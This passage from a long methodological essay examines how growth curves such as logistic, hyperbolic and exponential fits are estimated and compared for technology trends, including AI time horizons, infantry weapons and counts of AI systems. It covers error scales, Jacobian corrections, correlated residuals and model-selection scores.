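By contrast, the growth rate of a product of logistic curves falls from the start. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the product's growth rate is the sum of the individual curves' growth rates, each of which falls from the start. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyse a product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows at nearly k times the rate of a single curve. Between the first and last midpoints, its growth rate declines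 roughly linearly, and after that the product levels off.

Their theorem leaves out one detail of the model they fit to AI time horizons. The model multiplies a logistic curve for base models by 1 plus a multiple of a second logistic curve for reasoning. Because the 1 sets a floor under the second factor, that factor's growth rate can rise for a while. The fitted model can therefore accelerate, although a pure product of logistic curves can't.

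### A multi-logistic model of AI development

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of logistic curves to the history of AI and concludes that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 without a new theoretical breakthrough. Its main data are the cumulative numbers of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, in total and separately for academia, industry and collaborations between the two. It also uses cumulative counts of AI papers. Neither measures how well the systems perform. A chess program and a large language model each add one to the count of systems, which would grow at the same pace even if new systems were no better than old ones.

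The total number of systems follows three logistic waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024 and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. With these parameters, its relative growth rate rose from about 0.05 in 2000 to 0.15 in 2018 and then began to fall. Growth was superexponential for much of that time because the third wave was taking over from the second. The relative growth rate peaked about six years before the date Jin and colleagues give for the fastest development, because they measure speed in systems per year.

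They compared the model with an exponential, a polynomial, a single logistic and a log-periodic power law. The last is related to the hyperbola, and its growth depends on the time left before a critical date, with oscillations added. One of their scores was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and adds 2 points for every parameter, so a lower score is better.

| Curve | AIC for all AI systems |
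|---|---|
| Multi-logistic, three waves | 168.55 |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.88 |
| Single logistic | 371.08 |
| Exponential | 443.68 |
| Polynomial | 467.94 |

A lead of 0.33 over the log-periodic power law is negligible. The multi-logistic's lead was larger in the other series, at 70 points for academia and about 5 or 6 for industry and collaborations. However, some of the figures for the log-periodic curve are inconsistent. For academia, the squared error that Jin and colleagues report implies an AIC of about 125, but they report 156.55.

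The same check shows how many parameters Jin and colleagues counted for the other curves. The three-wave model has nine, three per wave, and its AIC includes the full penalty of 18 points, so in this narrow sense the penalty was fair. But the exponential's score matches a curve with only one adjustable parameter, although an exponential normally has two, a starting level and a growth rate. By a rough calculation, an exponential with both parameters free, growing at 0.13 a year, would come about as close to the three-wave curve as the single logistic came to the data. Jin and colleagues say the exponential's poor score strongly refutes continued exponential growth in AI, but the score may be poor largely because of the missing parameter.

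The penalty also doesn't account for the choice of how many waves to include. Jin and colleagues used three for the total and academia and two for the other series, based on the familiar history of AI's booms and slumps. Adding waves will nearly always improve the fit. *Two-parameter superposable S-curves* (2025) builds up complicated growth patterns in a similar way. Its fits improved with each added curve, and three curves already required seven parameters.

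The AIC formula also wrongly treats the 60 observations as independent. In a cumulative count, an unusually productive year raises every later total, so the series contains much less information than 60 independent measurements would. The large AIC differences in the table therefore exaggerate the strength of the evidence, though the single logistic would probably still be rejected after correcting for this.

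None of these scores tests the forecast, because the data end in 2023 and the model puts the midpoint of the third wave in 2024 and its ceiling at 2.4 times its 2023 level. Jin and colleagues find it reassuring that the paper counts also give a midpoint around 2024, but those counts also end in 2023, and logistic fits tend to put the midpoint near the end of the data, wherever that is.

### Estimating a ceiling before the midpoint

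The ceiling K affects the early part of a logistic curve only through the factor 1 − y/K. Suppose r is 0.35 and the observations stop when performance is at 5 per cent of its ceiling. By then the growth rate has fallen to 0.333, but it would have fallen to 0.341 if the ceiling were twice as high. To tell the two ceilings apart, an analyst would have to measure the growth rate to within a couple of per cent and know its starting value just as precisely.

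Sandberg and colleagues cite a sensitivity analysis of a growth model in which early data mostly constrain the initial growth rate and late data mostly constrain the ceiling, with the changeover around the midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) gives a similar result for simulated logistic data. With only early and middle observations, the confidence region for the ceiling was extremely wide.

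These difficulties arise even when growth is logistic, and it may not be. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve that is exactly exponential until performance reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect measurements taken before that point would not show where the ceiling lies. Fitting a logistic to those measurements would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the assumed formula rather than the data.

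They also ran a simulation in which the true ceiling was 1. They drew five noisy observations from before the midpoint, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the initial growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These results probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is the true ceiling.

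In practice, logistic forecasts tend to place the midpoint too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, and the estimated midpoint moved later with each forecast until the real midpoint arrived. They report that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. One published forecast from July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed repeatedly for decades.

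Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30 per cent of the curve. Waiting for more data solves the problem, but *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that a fit becomes reliable only when most of the development has already happened and little is left to forecast.

### The case for S-curves

Defenders of S-curves accept much of this. Modis, who by 2007 had been fitting logistic curves for 22 years, warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually one that gives recent points more weight. He repeats the advice in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review by 80 specialists, and adds that the forecaster must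 use judgement.

Modis also argues that forecasters can calculate the uncertainty of a logistic fit. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. This is useful for technologies that have passed their midpoint, but it doesn't help much before then, and it assumes that the underlying growth is logistic.

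Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later, even though he had corrected for the bias. He replied that the error was within the expected range.

Modis considers logistic growth a natural law that applies when something able to multiply competes for a limited resource. Sales of a new product qualify because the number of potential buyers is finite. It is less clear what storage density would be competing for. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) more cautiously treats S-curves as empirical regularities instead of laws. He warns that overconfident fits are especially likely for technologies in their formative phase.

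The best evidence for early forecasts comes from Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected growth data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested forecasts against later observations. Their forecasts used an asymmetric S-curve and drew on regularities across technologies. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they were made decades ahead, with the technology at 5 per cent of its eventual adoption.

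This shows that information from other technologies can partly make up for what an early series lacks. But all 120 technologies were mature, so the sample leaves out any that are still growing without a visible ceiling. For solar power, which is still growing, the 90 per cent range for annual output in 2050 is about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16. The data also measure adoption, which often has an obvious upper limit, such as every household, while performance rarely has a limit close enough to be useful.

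For a superexponential performance series, the relevant ceiling is that of a log-logistic curve, and even a modest error in estimating it matters a great deal. In the introduction's example, log y rises by 16 in total. Even if an analyst knew that figure to within 20 per cent, the ceiling on performance would still be uncertain by a factor of about 25 in either direction.

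## How the measure of performance bends the curve

Whether growth is superexponential depends on the measure as well as the technology. For the same computers, plotting the logarithm of calculations per second can produce a different kind of curve from plotting calculations per second directly. Only some changes of scale have this effect.

### Which changes of scale matter

A change of units, such as from megabits to gigabits, multiplies every value by the same number. This moves the curve up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, so the growth rate stays the same.

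Raising performance to a power p multiplies its logarithm, and therefore its growth rate at every date, by p. An exponential remains an exponential, and a hyperbola C/(T − t)^q becomes another hyperbola, C^p/(T − t)^(pq), with the same singularity date. For example, if a storage device packs its bits equally tightly in all three dimensions, the number of bits per centimetre is the cube root of the number per cubic centimetre. The number per centimetre therefore grows a third as fast, but either both measures are superexponential or neither is.

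Taking the logarithm of performance has a larger effect:

| Curve followed by y | Curve followed by y^p (p above 0) | Curve followed by log y |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Exponential, with p times the growth rate | Straight line, so the growth rate falls |
| Hyperbola | Hyperbola, with the same singularity date | Rises much more slowly, but still reaches infinity at the same date |
| Double exponential | Double exponential, with the same θ | Exponential plus a constant |

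The constant in the last row affects the logarithm's percentage growth rate. In Kurzweil's 2005 formula, the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 is a growing exponential minus 11. The logarithm is negative until about 1950, and its percentage growth rate falls from then on. If Kurzweil had used calculations per second per dollar, the constant would have been −14 and the logarithm would have stayed negative until about 1969. The zero of a logarithmic scale depends on the units, so it makes little sense to ask how fast a logarithm grows in percentage terms.

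Adding a constant can also create or remove acceleration. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 is exponential. Adding 10 to each number gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which grows by 9, 17 and then 29 per cent. Growth rates therefore need a measure with a true zero. Bits per dollar has one, since zero means no storage and doubling it means the same money stores twice as much.

A typical AI benchmark is a collection of tasks, and a system's score is the percentage it completes. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If they include many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement in a system can raise its score by 20 points. The score also can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth must eventually slow down however quickly the systems improve.

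An analyst who was free to choose any scale could turn any steadily rising series into an exponential, a hyperbola or a straight line. A claim of superexponential growth is informative only if the analyst had a reason for the scale that didn't depend on the shape of the trend.

### Eight centuries of small arms

Infantry weapons have no accepted measure of performance. Kott and colleagues collected data on more than 120 of them, mostly from Western Europe and the United States, and saw no regular growth in individual properties such as the energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon. They therefore looked for a combination of properties that did grow regularly, which they called a figure of regularity:

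F = k · V^a · D^b · M^c · R^d

Here V is muzzle velocity, D is the maximum effective range, M is the mass of the projectile and R is the maximum rate of fire. The method comes from a 1973 study of jet engines by Alexander and Nelson, who assumed an exponential trend. Kott and colleagues tried five trends and, for each, used least squares to estimate the exponents of F and the trend's parameters together.

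They then rescaled each result so that velocity had an exponent of 2, as it does in the formula for kinetic energy. This only raises F to a power, so it changes the speed of growth but not the kind of curve. With an exponent of 1, the doubling time of their preferred trend in 2000 would be 46 years instead of 23.

| Trend | Exponent of range | Exponent of mass | Exponent of rate of fire | R² | BIC | Forecast error |
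|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exponential | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| B: quadratic exponent | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| C: cubic exponent | 2.70 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
| D: double exponential | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| E: piecewise exponential | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

R² is the share of the variation that the trend accounts for. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) resembles the AIC, but its penalty for extra parameters grows with the number of observations. As with the AIC, a lower score is better. The forecast error is an average over three tests. In two, the exponents came only from weapons that existed by 1800, and the forecasts ran to 1900 and to 2015. In the third, the forecast ran from 1900 to 2015.

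Kott and colleagues rejected the exponential because it gave the rate of fire almost no weight, which they found implausible given how hard weapon designers had worked to increase it. Of the other four trends, they judged the quadratic exponent the best overall on simplicity, BIC, R² and forecast error. But the piecewise exponential has a better BIC and R², so the case for the quadratic depends on its simplicity and forecasts.

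Neither advantage is decisive. The BIC already penalises extra parameters, so treating simplicity as a separate advantage counts it twice. The piecewise curve breaks in 1832, so someone forecasting from 1800 would have had no data from which to estimate the slope after the break. That is a weakness in a forecasting tool, but it doesn't show that the curve describes the past badly.

The BIC formulas in the paper also contain errors. The standard formula is −2·log L + k·log n, where L is the maximised likelihood, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Kott and colleagues print a penalty of 2k·log n, twice the standard size, and define L as a log-likelihood, then take its logarithm again. If they used the doubled penalty in their calculations, it penalised curves with more parameters too heavily, so the piecewise exponential's lead over the quadratic would be at least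 as large under the standard formula.

They also print a version for normally distributed errors, in which the penalty is k·log n multiplied by σ²/n, where σ² is the error variance. The extra factor looks like a misplaced bracket, and it would make the penalty almost disappear. This version can only produce positive numbers, but all five reported scores are negative, so they must have come from a different calculation.

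### Fitting the measure to the trend

A more serious problem is that each trend uses different exponents to calculate F. Kott and colleagues' examples include a longbow from 1180 and an M27 assault rifle from 2008. The rifle's F is about 3,000 times the longbow's with the exponents from the exponential trend, about 38,000 times with those from the quadratic, and about a million times with those from the cubic.

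Most of the difference comes from the rate of fire. The longbow could shoot 5 arrows a minute, the Brown Bess musket of 1722 fired 3 rounds and the Berdan rifle of 1870 fired 7, but the M27 fires 700. Giving more weight to this property makes F bend upwards more sharply in recent times. The exponent for rate of fire rises from 0.02 with the exponential trend to 0.39 with the quadratic and 0.92 with the cubic, so trends with more curvature come with more curved measures of performance.

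A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any of the trends. The R² values all lie between 0.94 and 0.96, in part because the fitting procedure picked exponents to make F follow each trend closely. The BIC scores are also hard to compare, because likelihoods can rank curves only when they are fitted to the same data, and here each curve is fitted to a different series. The forecast test avoids some of this circularity by estimating the exponents from earlier weapons, but it still uses a different measure for each trend.

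The objection to the exponential is better evidence because it comes from knowledge of weapons rather than from the fit. F grows exponentially only if the rate of fire hardly counts, so anyone who thinks it matters a good deal has a reason to expect superexponential growth. This doesn't establish how strong the acceleration is, which depends on how much the rate of fire matters. A cleaner study would first settle the exponents, perhaps from battlefield simulations, and then fit the trends.

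The same dependence affects the forecast for 2050. The quadratic trend puts the base-10 logarithm of F about 0.80 above that of the best existing weapon. Kott and colleagues added up improvements already under discussion and got 0.78, which they took as a sign that the forecast was feasible. A 70 per cent increase in range accounts for 0.54 of the 0.78. It would contribute 0.42 with the exponent from the exponential trend and 0.62 with the exponent from the cubic trend. Kott and colleagues also warn that a higher F does not necessarily mean a better weapon, and they leave open whether F measures performance at all.

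### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time horizon is also a constructed measure, but its units are minutes and hours. METR usually reports the 50 per cent horizon, which is the length of tasks that a system completes half the time. Task length here means how long a person would take, and AI systems usually finish much faster. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes.

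*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. The current suite has 228 tasks, most of them related to software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

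Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times without help. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with p as the probability of success and t as the human time in minutes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

The left-hand side is zero when p is 50 per cent, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, a system with α = 6 and β = 1 would have a horizon of 64 minutes. On this curve, its chance of success would be 88 per cent on a 16-minute task and 12 per cent on a 256-minute task. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about 24 minutes.

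The results are imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

This calculation does not use the systems' release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian emphasise, the growth of time horizons is an empirical finding, whereas Kott and colleagues used the dates of the weapons to construct F. However, the method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

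### Task length and difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which could rise at different speeds for short and long tasks but had to be the same for every system. In a second version of the model, they also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

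The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted success in each group from a model fitted to the other four. Both of their models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The predictions for the strongest systems were nearly the same, so the flat region barely changes the estimates for recent AI.

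It has a more general consequence for the shape of the trend. Let d be the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time, and let x be the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon, so that d = f(x). If d increases over time, then

dx/dt = (dd/dt)/f′(x)

where t is now the date. The left-hand side is the number of doublings per year. Suppose d rises by one unit a year. If each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, the horizon doubles every year. If each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit, it doubles every three months, even though progress in d is no faster.

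The time horizon would therefore grow superexponentially under steady progress if additional length added less and less difficulty. If difficulty approached a ceiling as tasks got longer, steady progress would pass that ceiling at a finite date and the horizon would become infinite. The present data can't show whether this happens because the longest tasks take only about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue beyond that length, and it could just as easily steepen as flatten.

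Their model also estimates each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), so METR's straight-line method may be measuring ability and labelling it in minutes. Ability can rise steadily or speed up, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, so it has no percentage growth rate and can't be exponential or superexponential.

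### Does AI capability have a natural scale?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure can show how fast AI capability is growing. Test scores can show that one system is better than another. To say that progress is speeding up, an analyst also has to know that equal steps on the scale are equal improvements in capability, and Lewis thinks nobody knows this for any current measure.

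Lewis finds that the logarithm of a system's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the percentage of METR's tasks that it completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 percentage points. Results that look linear as a score therefore look exponential as a horizon. He suggests that this is because the time a person needs for a task appears to grow exponentially with its difficulty. On this view, capability is closer to the logarithm of the horizon than to the horizon itself.

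He adds that treating the horizon as proportional to capability has odd implications. By his figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6, which would make that single update a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. But every exponential eventually behaves like this. When storage per dollar more than doubles, the increase exceeds all earlier gains, and nobody finds that absurd, because the claim is only about bits per dollar. The example is a good reason not to equate the horizon with capability, but it doesn't show that the horizon's growth is an illusion.

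Lewis also thinks the choice of tasks could explain an apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks with many steps. If a task has 20 steps and a system completes each one 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the task 36 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes 67 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability could therefore look like faster progress once systems had moved on to the longer tasks. An actual acceleration could produce the same pattern.

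### Task length in its own units

One reply is that task length is worth measuring whether or not it is proportional to capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is sceptical of most trends in benchmark scores but makes an exception for time horizons because they estimate a real-world quantity. METR mainly aimed to find the rate of growth and to predict when AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours), and both aims can be stated entirely in hours.

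Lewis grants part of this, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but he doubts that horizons are a good guide to economic value. In 2025 and 2026 horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain. METR agrees that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. These are good reasons for caution about the economic value of longer horizons, but the shape of their growth is a separate question, and they are measured in hours, a scale with a true zero.

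The reply requires METR to measure human time consistently. Many errors would be harmless. If METR had timed people twice as fast at everything, every horizon would be half as long, but the growth rate would be the same. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25 per cent, again with little effect on the trend. Errors that affect only the long tasks matter more, because they stretch or compress one end of the scale. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated times instead of human timings. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

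## Fitting the curves and checking the residuals

Even when everyone accepts the measure, a fitted curve depends on what the analyst assumes about the errors. The two most important assumptions are whether errors grow with performance and whether an error in one year makes a similar error likely in the next. The analyst then uses a computer to find the parameters with the highest likelihood, and checks the residuals to see whether the assumptions were reasonable. If they weren't, the analyst changes the curve or the error model and fits again.

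Koh and Magee, who collected the information technology data, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. That method assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are independent, have constant variance and are normally distributed. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that the trend was not straight and the errors were not independent, so they replaced those two assumptions and kept the others.

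### Choosing the error scale

The most common way to fit a curve is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals. It gives the same curve as maximum likelihood if the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. The variance can't be equal on both the raw and logarithmic scales. Least squares on raw values assumes errors have the same absolute size at every level of performance, while on logarithms it assumes they have the same proportional size.

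Fitting the curve in minutes or in logarithms changes how much each observation influences the fit. Suppose a curve misses two AI time horizons by 10 per cent, one of 4 minutes and one of 5 hours. In minutes, the errors are 0.4 and 30, so after squaring, the error on the longer horizon counts more than 5,000 times as much. In logarithms, the two errors count equally.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the limited set of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. A 4-minute horizon could be anywhere from 2 to 8 minutes, and a 5-hour horizon from 2.5 to 10 hours. In natural logarithms, both ranges extend 0.69 above and below the estimate, so logarithms are the better scale for these data.

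### A hyperbola that seemed to win

In August 2025, shortly after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that AI time horizons followed a hyperbola. It compared hyperbolas of the form C/(T − t)^q with an exponential. With q = 2, the hyperbola had a total squared error of 0.2088, against 1.2915 for the exponential, and its singularity, T, was in May 2026.

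Another user, gjm, read the code and found that it had fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, and then scored both on the raw horizons. The exponential was bound to do badly on a score that its fitting procedure had not tried to minimise. gjm refitted each curve on the other scale:

| Curve | Total squared error when fitted to raw horizons | Total squared error when fitted to logarithms |
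|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 0.2088 | about 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.1067 | 1.2915 |

The original comparison was between the top left figure and the bottom right one. Within either column, the exponential fits better. In a comment under the post, gjm gave 0.141 instead of 0.2088 for the hyperbola, which doesn't change the ranking. The right-hand column is less informative than it looks, because gjm seems to have measured these errors on the raw scale too, where a hyperbola close to its singularity can miss by a huge amount. A sum of squared logarithmic errors would have been a cleaner test. The post's author agreed that the original comparison was wrong and added a correction.

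The early systems also have little influence on the raw fits. gjm's raw exponential reaches one hour in late February 2025 and grows at a rate of 1.84 per year, which gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 1.6 minutes, while METR's estimate is about 4 minutes. This miss, by more than a factor of two, contributes less than 2 per cent of the total squared error.

The post's author noticed that the hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose, up to q = 40, which was another sign that something was wrong. The best hyperbola was almost an exponential, because each doubling takes 98 per cent as long as the one before when q = 40, compared with 71 per cent when q = 2.

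The author limited q to 3 for other reasons. Comparable exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and the author expected the singularity to follow within months of the first month-long horizon. An analyst may use outside knowledge this way, but the singularity date then comes largely from that knowledge. In the post's results, each extra unit of q delayed the singularity by about six and a half months. At that rate, the singularity would fall around 2047 with q = 40.

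*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that METR had already tried a hyperbola and that it fitted poorly, whereas an exponential had an R² of at least 0.96 on 12 frontier systems. People still fit curves to raw horizons, however. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) estimates the midpoint of an S-curve by minimising the mean squared error in raw horizons, so its estimate depends mostly on the few systems with the longest horizons.

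### Comparing likelihoods across scales

An analyst who is unsure which error scale is right may want to compare a curve fitted to raw values with one fitted to logarithms. The two sums of squared errors are in different units, squared hours and squared logarithms, so the analyst has to compare likelihoods instead, after correcting them for the change of scale.

The correction is necessary because a likelihood for continuous data is a density, or probability per unit, and the two scales have different units. A small step dy in performance is a step of dy/y in its logarithm. The density of y is therefore the density of log y divided by y. Over a whole series, this gives

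log L(raw) = log L(logarithms) − Σ log yᵢ

The last term is the Jacobian term. If performance y is exactly 100, as the curve predicts, and the error in log y has a standard deviation of 0.2, the density is 1.99 per unit of log y but 0.0199 per unit of y.

Leaving out the Jacobian term can reverse the result. Cole (2019), in *R-sig-mixed-models Digest, Vol 147, Issue 14*, simulated 100 random counts with an average of about 5. Without the term, a model of the counts had an AIC of 422.9, and a model of their logarithms had a much lower AIC of 128.1. The logarithm of a typical count is about 1.5, so the term adds roughly 300 points to the second AIC, making it slightly worse than the first.

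A corrected likelihood still measures the fit of the curve and the error model together. If a hyperbola with logarithmic errors fits better than an exponential with raw errors, the improvement may come from the logarithmic errors rather than the hyperbola. To compare the curves, the analyst should use the same error model for both.

### Choosing how errors are correlated

Errors in a performance series are rarely independent. If the best disk of 1960 lies above the long-term trend, the best disk of 1961 probably does too, because it uses much of the same technology. Nagy and colleagues described this with the covariance

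σ² · exp(−|t − t′|/ρ)

where t and t′ are the dates of two observations, σ² is the variance of a single error and ρ is the time over which the correlation fades. With ρ = 5 years, errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.82. This drops to 0.37 at five years and 0.02 at twenty. The formula uses only the gap between dates, so it also works for historical data with many missing years.

Correlation between errors reduces the amount of information in a series. Suppose we want to estimate the average level of a series with no trend from 50 yearly observations. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/50. With ρ = 5 years, the covariances between years make the variance about nine times as large, so the 50 observations contain only as much information as 5.5 independent ones. As a rough rule, a long series contains the equivalent of one independent observation for every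 2ρ years.

A similar problem affects estimates of the growth rate. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms of 50 such observations, the true standard error of the growth rate is about 3.2 times the typical estimate from ordinary regression. Part of the gap arises because the line fits some of the correlated error, which makes the residuals too small. An analyst who assumes independent errors will therefore conclude far too often that the growth rate has changed.

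Nagy and colleagues also tried three other formulas for the correlation (linear, spherical and rational quadratic) and chose the exponential one because it gave the highest likelihood. Under this formula, the correlation rises to 1 as the gap between two dates shrinks to zero, so two machines built in the same month would have to miss the curve by the same amount. The model therefore can't account for mistakes in individual figures, such as a misprinted speed. Adding a separate, independent error to each observation would solve the problem but require one more parameter.

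### Maximising the likelihood

With this covariance, we can calculate the likelihood one observation at a time. Let rᵢ be the residual at date tᵢ, and let φᵢ = exp(−(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)/ρ) be its correlation with the previous one. The best prediction of rᵢ from the earlier residuals is φᵢrᵢ₋₁. We can then compute the one-step error

eᵢ = (rᵢ − φᵢrᵢ₋₁) / (σ√(1 − φᵢ²))

which measures how far the residual lies from its prediction, in standard deviations. If the model is right, the one-step errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

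For example, suppose σ is 0.2, ρ is 5 years, and the residuals are 0.30 in 1950 and 0.25 in 1952. Residuals two years apart have a correlation of 0.67, so the predicted residual for 1952 is 0.20. The actual residual is 0.05 higher, which is only a third of the prediction's standard deviation. An analyst who assumed independence would have counted the 1952 observation as 1.25 standard deviations from the curve.

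The likelihood is the product of the normal densities of all these residuals, each centered on the residual's predicted value. For each series separately, Nagy and colleagues used a standard routine in the statistical software R to find the values of σ, ρ and the curve's parameters that together maximize the likelihood.

The search can fail in several ways. A hyperbola has no value after its singularity, so T has to be later than the last observation. If the data are close to exponential, the computer may push T and q towards infinity without converging. The Box-Cox formula avoids this because λ approaches 0 instead. For a piecewise exponential, the likelihood can have several peaks as the break date moves past different observations, so the analyst should start the search from many dates. It also helps to fix λ at a series of values and record the best likelihood for each. The forum post's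 trial of different values of q was an informal version of this, and it revealed the near-exponential.

### Inspecting the residuals

The simplest check is to plot the residuals against time. They should scatter around zero throughout. If an exponential is fitted to a series whose growth rate is rising, the residuals form a U. For example, the best-fitting exponential for noise-free values of the introduction's divergent curve at years 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 leaves residuals of 0.14, −0.06, −0.15, −0.10 and 0.16. An upside-down U means that the data bend upward less than the fitted curve.

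Counting runs makes the same check less dependent on visual judgment. A run is an unbroken sequence of residuals with the same sign. If 10 positive and 10 negative residuals come in random order, they form 11 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A U-shaped pattern has only three runs, which would be very unlikely by chance. But correlated errors produce long runs even around the right curve, so the analyst should also count runs among the one-step errors.

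One way to check for autocorrelation is to take every pair of residuals, halve the squared difference between them and plot the result against the gap in years. Textbooks usually recommend comparing each residual with the one before it, which is misleading if some neighbouring observations are one year apart and others twenty. For independent errors, the plot is flat on average. With the covariance above, it follows σ²(1 − exp(−gap/ρ)), rising at first and then levelling off. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 5 years, it goes from 0.007 at one year to 0.025 at five and 0.039 at twenty. If the plot never levels off, the errors may be accumulating, or the curve may have the wrong shape.

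It is often hard to tell whether correlated residuals come from correlated noise or from a wrong curve. A wrong curve leaves smooth residuals, and if the correlation time ρ is estimated freely, the fit can treat them as strongly correlated noise. The one-step errors then look fine even though the curve is wrong. One warning sign is a fitted ρ that is a large fraction of the length of the series.

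Changing variance appears as a funnel in the residuals. A fit to raw values typically has small residuals at the start and large ones at the end, which suggests switching to logarithms. Logarithms don't always fix this, because some observations are less precise than others. For example, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends down by a factor of 2.7 and up by a factor of more than 4. A better error model would give each system its own variance, and perhaps a longer tail on the upper side. According to a later addition to the forum post, the fits should have taken METR's intervals into account.

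To check normality, the analyst can sort the one-step errors and plot them against the values expected from a normal sample of that size. The points should lie near a straight line. In a sample of 20, the largest error should be around 1.9 standard deviations. If it is 4, a single observation may be distorting the whole fit, and an error distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, would limit its influence. With only 20 observations, this check will detect only severe departures from normality.

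Finally, the analyst should refit the curve without the first few points and again without the last few, because points at the ends have the most influence on curvature. If we fit a quadratic to the logarithms of 20 evenly spaced observations, the last observation determines 37 per cent of its own fitted value, compared with 11 per cent for one in the middle. The data also tend to be weakest at the ends of a long series, since early figures may be historians' guesses and nobody has yet had time to correct the latest ones. Nagy and colleagues left out a figure for a 2001 supercomputer after Magee confirmed that it was wrong. If the acceleration disappears when the analyst removes two or three points, the evidence for it came mainly from those points.

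### Why records are not ordinary data

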